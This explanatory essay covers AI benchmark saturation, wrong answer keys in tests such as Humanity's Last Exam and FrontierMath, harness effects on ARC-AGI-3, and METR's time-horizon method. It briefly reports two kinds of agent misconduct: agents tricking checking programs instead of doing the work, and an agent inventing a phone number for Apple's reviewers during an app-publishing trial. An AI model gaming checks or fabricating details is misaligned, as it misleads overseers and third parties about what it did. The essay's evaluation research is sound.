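GSM8K consists of school word problems that OpenAI paid people to write. By 2026 the few mistakes models still made on it were mostly curiosities. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions one problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong. The problem is a trick question, probably by accident, and people get it wrong too.

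MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, covers 57 subjects from law to virology. Its makers wrote few of the questions themselves. Students collected them from free online sources, as Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) recount in *Are We Done with MMLU?*

People who had or were working towards doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's questions, which outsiders could not answer with a web search. Skilled non-experts scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question, and experts in the relevant field scored 65%. Models overtook the experts within about a year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated".

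The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. One question is how many pairs of tendons a certain hummingbird bone supports. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to try every question on leading models first, and only those the models failed went on to human reviewers. About 70,000 attempts yielded 13,000 such questions, from which the reviewers chose the final set.

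This filter guaranteed low scores at the start, but they rose quickly afterwards. By January 2026 the leading model scored 38.3% and the runner-up 25.3% (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*), so the exam still separated the best models.

FrontierMath comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had mathematicians write new problems and has published only twelve of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A program checks the answers. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that all models scored under 2% in November 2024 and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on Tier 4 by June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's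 Tier 4 score as 98%. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means about one miss, and a much stronger successor could gain only that one problem.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can read the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. This is awkward because OpenAI's own models take the exam. But this access probably does not explain most of the progress, because Claude Fable 5 reached 88% without it.

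Riemer and Peter object that exam scores mean something different for machines. A student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, whereas developers can optimise a model for the exam itself. Bostrom objected to IQ items on much the same grounds. In mathematics the evidence now goes against this objection, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems, whose answers nobody could have memorised. It is less clear what a correct answer about hummingbird tendons predicts.

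### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set out to measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They define a benchmark as saturated when the differences between its top models are too small to be statistically reliable and the models' scores are approaching the highest level that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has *stagnated*. Top models may be tied at 20% because the items are too hard for all of them, and a new kind of model can break the tie. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 as an example in their slides for the paper.

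Their saturation index starts from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both as fractions. They divide this gap by its standard error to get R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of items. If the five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.6 standard errors, and very high when it is at least 0.9.

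Of 60 text benchmarks widely used by developers and researchers, 29 had high or very high saturation on the index, including 14 with very high saturation. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when all the properties were analysed together.

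Benchmark size was the other consistent predictor of saturation, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Part of this effect comes from how the index is defined, because a larger n makes R larger for the same gap.

Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Several, such as BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, had remained useful for years. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may still explain some of the difference.

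Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions secret protects a benchmark from saturation, but this is weak evidence against secrecy because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the saturation rate from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four private benchmarks were saturated, and the researchers would find no difference.

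The count of 29 also depends heavily on one choice. In place of the actual number of items, Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, so 500 items count as 22 and 2,500 count as 50. They explain that benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and that the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and low saturation. But a large test really does have a smaller sampling error. Putting the full number back multiplies R² by √n, which changes the index a great deal for the five benchmarks they present as examples:

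| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with square root | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | practically 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | practically 0 |

The lead of 11.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam is nearly nine ordinary standard errors. With the square root, it is only 1.2, which would not meet the usual significance threshold of 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues cite. Yet they say this benchmark still separates models strongly.

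When the researchers used the full number of items instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same saturation category. This makes the order fairly reliable, but not the claim that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

Many items resemble one another, and scores can shift when a tester rewords the instructions, so a formula that assumes independent items understates the uncertainty in a model's score. But because all the models answer the same items, the gap between two models' scores is usually more precise than the formula implies. Testers could measure the real uncertainty by running each model several times with differently worded instructions.

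The index also does not measure closeness to the ceiling, the second condition of the definition. LiveBench gets 0.99 because its top models are tied at about 79%, a tie that Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore become useful again without anyone changing them.

### Wrong answer keys

The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks benchmarks by a combination of how well they separate models, how well they resist saturation and how widely developers use them. Humanity's Last Exam ranks first, but none of the three scores measures whether a benchmark's answer key is correct.

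Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions checked. Some questions are unclear or have several correct options, and others have the wrong option marked as correct. The answer key for one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, though the two formulas mean the same thing.

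A model that knew every answer but lost a point on each faulty question would score 93.5% on MMLU. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because the answer key can still give the expected answer to an unclear question. Models that score just above 90% may therefore have very little left to gain on the test.

This ceiling is clearest in the virology questions. Ten strong models scored between 55% and 60% on the full sample, and between 86% and 93% after Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to a tie for first.

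A model can score above such a ceiling only by making the same mistakes as the key. On the faulty questions in law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the questions during training. A score above the ceiling would therefore be a reason to distrust it.

Humanity's Last Exam has a much higher error rate. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used such a tool and independent experts to check the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*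 reports that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

The difficulty filter increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Such questions nearly always pass the filter, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, almost all of those 2,100 would have passed, making up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. Any exam that selects for questions models get wrong will also collect wrong keys, and their share will grow as models get stronger.

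In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions on the exam. They found 668 sound as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Not every revision concerned the answer, so these figures do not give the rate of wrong answer keys. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

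Specialists wrote the FrontierMath problems and experts reviewed them, but some still contained errors. Epoch AI first estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For version 2, released in June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

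Errors like these can mislead people about how much room for progress remains, even when they don't change the rankings. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written before the audit, reported that models had solved 57% of the problems. It allowed for errors in 10%, which Epoch considered cautious, and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. The audit later changed or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably so flawed that no correct answer would have been accepted.

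### One model, two scores

Even with perfect answer keys, a score depends on how the tester connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid. The model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, and ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public. Earlier models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

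In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two *harnesses*, the software that shows a game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but with both at the maximum, the scores are still 62.7% and 98.6%.

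The choice of harness even determines whether the benchmark is saturated. Astra's six reasoning settings scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness but between 96.7% and 99.9% in the other, which leaves hardly any room for a better model to score higher.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised an older model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as customers. ARC Prize prefers to use the same plain harness for every company's models, and believes a future general AI should be able to manage with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

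The higher score is fairer for comparison with people, because the human players did not forget their reasoning after every move. The lower score partly reflects how well the model takes notes. Even without OpenAI's features, Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard test, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far.

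### Who can write harder items?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the supply of people who can write good test questions will limit AI testing. As models improve, only harder questions can distinguish the best models from each other. Writing such questions takes deep knowledge of a field, judgement that written rules don't capture, familiarity with how AI models fail, and skill in designing questions with defensible answers. Few people have all of these. Ten thousand less expert writers cannot replace a hundred of the best, because they would mostly produce questions that leading models already solve. In their model, the cost of a useful question therefore rises faster and faster as AI improves.

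Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies invest too little in good benchmarks because everyone benefits from them but only the maker bears the cost. Companies also have a reason to favour benchmarks on which their own models do well. Esposito and Zhang propose public funding and independent oversight, with secret questions but open procedures.

Their evidence for the scarcity is pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. More than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned an average of 15 to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The quarter with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more.

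The 50% premium shows that hard evaluation work pays well, but it is weak evidence of how many people could write the next FrontierMath. The data cover training and evaluation tasks in general, and the premium is modest if people with the skill are about to run out. The accelerating cost is an assumption of the model.

The audits are stronger evidence for Esposito and Zhang's view. Checking a hard question takes much the same expertise as writing it, and even FrontierMath's reviewers missed most of the errors. Esposito and Zhang's model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that harder questions can still be written at a higher cost, even when AI surpasses everyone who could write them.

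### Alternatives to a fixed exam

Epoch AI says reasoning benchmarks have traditionally used text-only questions that are easy to grade, take experts a few hours, and are still too hard for AI. It considers this combination obsolete and suggests giving up at least one of these features. Adding pictures is a simple way to make an exam harder. When its staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked which step of the manual first used each part, top models scored around 40%. Epoch AI also suggests long series of games and tasks that human experts cannot do, including the unsolved problems in its FrontierMath: Open Problems.

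Harder exams of the usual kind are still worth writing, since developers have learned something from each one for a year or more. But the recent exams have not stayed useful any longer than the old ones, even though their writers cost far more to hire.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposes giving models a few long, messy real-world tasks and closely studying what they do. In the first trial, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also invented a phone number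 for Apple's reviewers. An exam with stored answers would probably have missed both the cost of the checking and the invented number.

Such trials have no maximum score, but they also lack a scale. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the trials cannot rank models cleanly, because the same model's results may vary more between runs than results differ between models. The trials also need experts to judge the work, and the internet changes between trials. They are better at showing early that something has become possible than at measuring how much better one model is than another.

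Epoch AI also suggests evaluating AI systems in the ways people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria, refined over decades, that they used for human contestants. An AI system could also submit a paper to a law review or enter a short-story contest. This approach requires no new exam or answer key, and its standards are already meaningful to people in the field.

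The Olympiad has an ordinary ceiling because its maximum score is 42 points. A conference's best-paper prize has no such ceiling because the judges compare the papers with one another, but the judges must still be able to tell which of two papers is better.

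## METR's time horizon: ability in human working hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, reports ability in hours of human work, a unit people outside the field already understand. A percentage on an exam doesn't show how much of a person's work a model could take over. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

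### From stopwatch to curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a day. Each task comes with a program that checks the result.

METR first pays professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. When nobody has tried a task or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

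The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. METR's staff look through suspicious runs for cases where the agent tricked the checking program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as testers do for exam items:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope that METR fits separately for each model. Apart from the slope, this is the Rasch formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. An ordinary test derives an item's difficulty from how many test-takers fail it, whereas METR uses the time the task takes people, which lets it express ability in hours.

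The success rate is 50% when t equals h. For any other success rate p, the length of task the model can manage is

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. These two figures imply a slope of about 0.6. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

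A model with an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall may have a much higher or lower chance on a particular one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore misses much of what makes a task hard for a model. Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, whereas METR's kind of curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

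A thousand one-hour maths problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. To count as a long task, the work must be a single piece that people could not easily divide among themselves, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Without this rule, anyone could raise the test's ceiling by combining easy tasks.

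### Where the tasks run out

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the original tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, one fewer than before, and relied on estimates for the rest.

The new tasks made the results more precise. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model at the time, had a horizon of about five hours, and the top of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new tasks also changed earlier estimates, lowering those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time of the best horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, and METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different mix of difficulties.

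The larger task set was hard enough for only a few weeks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the benchmark nearly saturated and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. At the recent rate of doubling, the interval covers about a year of progress.

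The interval is wide partly because the curve is shallow. With a slope of 0.6, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only about a third, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in hours. If Opus 4.6 really succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, a difference of three tasks among 31 long ones, its horizon would be about 24 hours.

None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, so the results hardly constrain the far end of the curve. A model that solved every task would get an infinite horizon estimate, for the same reason that a perfect exam paper gives an infinite ability estimate. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

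### How solid were the 12 hours?

As the best models approached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, METR's choices in analysing the results began to matter more. Alexander Barry examined these choices in a March 2026 research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The table shows how several changes to them affect the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
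|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | just over 8 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks and the same correction | 5.3 hours |

The note came after a mistake was found in METR's fitting program. Until 3 March, the program penalised steep slopes (a common technique called *regularisation*), which made every curve slightly too shallow. In the strongest models, this pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

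For the second row of the table, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record.

The reason is that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Under maximum likelihood, such a failure counts very heavily against a curve that made success almost certain. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, about ten times as much as for a failure at even odds. The best fit is therefore a shallow curve that never puts the chance of success on easy tasks very close to 100%. But a shallow curve also falls slowly on long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

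Once the failures on short tasks are gone, the curve can be steeper. METR's rounded figures imply that the slope rises from about 0.6 to almost 1, which gives these success rates:

| Length of task | Curve from the real results | Curve with every short task solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 62% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

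Both curves have to fit the same results on tasks above 15 minutes, and they nearly agree at five and a half hours. The steeper curve then falls to 50% at 9 hours.

Letting each model have its own slope creates a serious flaw, because a model's estimate can fall when it does better. If the slope is fixed, extra successes always raise the estimate, because the expected score has to match the actual one. Barry tested the curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the version with one slope for all models predicted the results best. He also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, which allows for careless failures as Barton and Lord's upper limit does for students. Across all the reasonable curve shapes, the highest 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the lowest.

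The choice of tasks mattered even more. METR has published the text and solutions of about 15% of its tasks. Leaving these out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the solutions, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks in which the aim is to optimise something. Opus 4.6 is especially good at such problems. A measure of general software ability should not shift by several hours because of five tasks, whether or not the model had an unfair advantage on them.

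Barry still found that most reasonable choices kept the horizon inside METR's published interval. He considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the interval already allows for it. So the 12-hour figure was a poor estimate of the model's horizon, but METR had described the uncertainty fairly well.

### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats the length of each task as exact. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length. Researchers' estimates were less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. A task listed at 16 hours could take 4 hours or 64.

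The longest task times tend to be overestimates, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to end up among the longest. Children chosen for very high IQs tend to score lower when retested for the same reason. Strong models then get credit for longer tasks than they actually completed. Barry estimated the effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how much the horizon of Opus 4.6 grew, and extending the trend backwards to zero error. This gave a horizon of 7.6 hours, but he does not put much weight on the figure. Adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

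Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose two of four programmers finish a task in three hours and the other two give up after a day. METR would record three hours, although the typical programmer would need much longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Nobody has yet shown how the two corrections combine, so it isn't clear whether METR's figures are too high or too low.

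The estimated rate of progress is more reliable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. The trend would be wrong if the error depended on task difficulty. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest programmers. Those tasks would then look too short, and the chart would understate growth.

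The contractors METR times are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Is every tenfold rise the same?

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI systems. They used a version of the Rasch model to estimate each task's difficulty from METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, relying mainly on which models had solved it. They then fitted a flexible curve to show how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans.

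Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for them than one that takes 3. Once a model could do the shorter tasks in this stretch, it could do most of the longer ones too, so its horizon rose sharply with little gain in ability. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

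Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a logistic curve with one shared slope did, by all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-generation models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to hours. After they stretched the scale to match METR's, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of ability in logits, and its hour labels are misleading in the flat region. This makes the steady upward trend more believable as a trend in ability but weakens the claim that METR is measuring hours.

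The best models passed the flat region long ago, but nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again between a week and a month, a small improvement could move a model's horizon from one to the other. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the chart could flatten while models keep improving as fast as before.

Gregory Lewis is more sceptical. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that benchmarks can usually show which model is better but not how much better. This is the old dispute about equal units, and measuring in hours only partly settles it. Hours are a natural unit for a particular purpose, like the time on the engineer's stopwatch in Ballou's factory. A company that wants to know how much paid work it can hand over has good reason to count hours, even if going from 3 minutes to 30 takes little extra ability.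 A researcher who wants to know whether progress is speeding up also needs to know how difficulty changes with human time, and Nguyen and Fithian's work covers this only for tasks of up to 30 hours.

Human time is also a much better guide to difficulty in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. The measure may not make sense for questions about videos. Models answered more than half of the questions on videos about an hour long, but a person needs an hour to watch such a video even if the question is easy.

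### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR replaced the exhausted set on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the abilities that would help AI systems do AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

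The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes this figure to The Information, a technology news site, and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models. He says the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown to 40 hours in a little over six months, which fits the date of GPT-6 Astra. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

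A time horizon of 40 hours, or a working week, is still a rougher figure than the five hours measured for Opus 4.5 a year earlier. The lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates, and Barry's comparison suggests that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more. The 40-hour figure could therefore reflect the researchers' guesses as much as the model's performance, although errors in those guesses would affect the level of the time horizon more than its rate of growth.

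METR found that models were much less impressive on tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

One explanation is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the result, but is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's standard tasks must also be checkable by a program, so they are a sample of the work that developers can most easily train models to do, and progress on them probably overstates progress in general. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier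 tasks, and that they succeed much less often when testers judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

The judgement tasks have measurement problems of their own. If every AI-designed evaluation is useless, the test has a floor instead of a ceiling, and a model that comes close to a useful design gets the same result as one that produces nonsense. If a model designed better evaluations than METR's researchers could, it might not get credit for them.

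### Showing what a model cannot do

Time horizons have a practical use in safety. If a model fails every task that a dangerous project would require, its developer can argue that it cannot yet carry out the project. The test then sets an upper bound on the model's capability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this method is failing because models now pass the tests that once showed their limits.

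A saturated test still gives a useful lower bound on ability, but the upper bound is usually what matters for safety. Suppose a safety rule required extra precautions for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. The results showed fairly clearly that Opus 4.6 could handle five-hour tasks, but they could not rule out a horizon above 40 hours, because the interval reached 66.

Without a suitable test, developers have to rely on opinion. In one case described in the same essay, researchers judged that Claude could not take over the whole job of a fully remote junior researcher at Anthropic. People who use a model every day may well be right, but their judgment has no error bar, and they may work for the company that wants to release the model.

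Longer tasks would restore the upper bound, but they are expensive. GPQA cost about $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics in 2024. If METR timed two people at $100 an hour on each of 31 tasks that take a working week, the timing alone would cost about $250,000, even if everyone succeeded at the first attempt. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, tasks at the limit of the best model become ten times as long each year, so timing them would cost about $2.5 million a year later.

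Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If the trend continued, the best model's horizon would pass 3.6 months of full-time human work in early 2028. From then on, timing a person on a task as long as the horizon would take longer than the horizon took to double, so the result would be out of date when it arrived. Hiring more people would not make a long task go faster, because METR's definition excludes tasks that divide easily. METR would have to rely on estimates, as it already does for most tasks of eight hours or more.

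### Tasks that no person could finish

A task that no human ever completes has no human time to estimate, because the geometric mean is taken over successful attempts. Treating the task's length as infinite doesn't help. METR's formula would then give every model with a finite horizon no chance of success, and a single success would make a model's horizon infinite.

A task may have no human time because it is too long for one person to finish. A working life of 40 years contains about 80,000 hours. If the horizon is one working week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in early 2030. In theory, one generation could hand the work to the next, and a task of 200,000 hours would take two and a half working lives. No tester could observe it, and newcomers would spend much of their time learning what their predecessors knew, but an estimate in hours would still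 mean something.

Hours are a much less meaningful measure of difficulty when a task is too hard for people. A person who cannot find the idea behind a proof in a year may not find it in fifty. METR's existing method has a mild form of this problem. If one programmer in twenty solves a problem in half an hour and the other nineteen never do, its length is half an hour, the same as a routine job that everyone completes in that time. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts helps, but it needs some successes. If nobody has solved a task, a researcher who enters 1,000 hours for it is guessing how long it would take a person with abilities that nobody has.

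A task can also take people a long time just because they are slow at it. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes about a million single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, that is almost 14 working weeks, while an ordinary computer needs a tiny fraction of a second. By this measure, a program that can only multiply would have a longer horizon than GPT-6 Astra. METR avoids this result by letting people use the same tools as the agents, which reduces the human time to about a minute. But the human time then depends on what tools are available when it is measured. If the people being timed could also use the latest AI agents, most of METR's tasks would become short, and a model's horizon would shrink even though the model hadn't changed.

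Testers could still compare models with one another on tasks beyond human ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated task difficulties largely from the models' own successes and failures, and a plain Rasch model can do this without any human completion times. This approach would need tasks that some models solve and others do not, and a reliable way to check the results. It would express abilities in logits, which nobody could convert into hours of human work.

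## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests on one scale

Testers can also compare models without timing any people, by *linking* tests: using the test-takers that different tests share to put their results on one scale. Epoch AI links dozens of published benchmarks to produce its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single number for general ability. The index can remain useful after a benchmark saturates, because Epoch AI can add a harder one.

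### Linking two tests

Five models in Epoch AI's data from 2025 took both GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and the OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a difficult maths contest for American high-school students. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock contest. These scores put the model's ability 2.3 logits above the difficulty of GSM8K and 2.6 logits below that of the mock contest, so the mock contest is 4.9 logits harder than GSM8K. This assumes that both tests separate models equally sharply.

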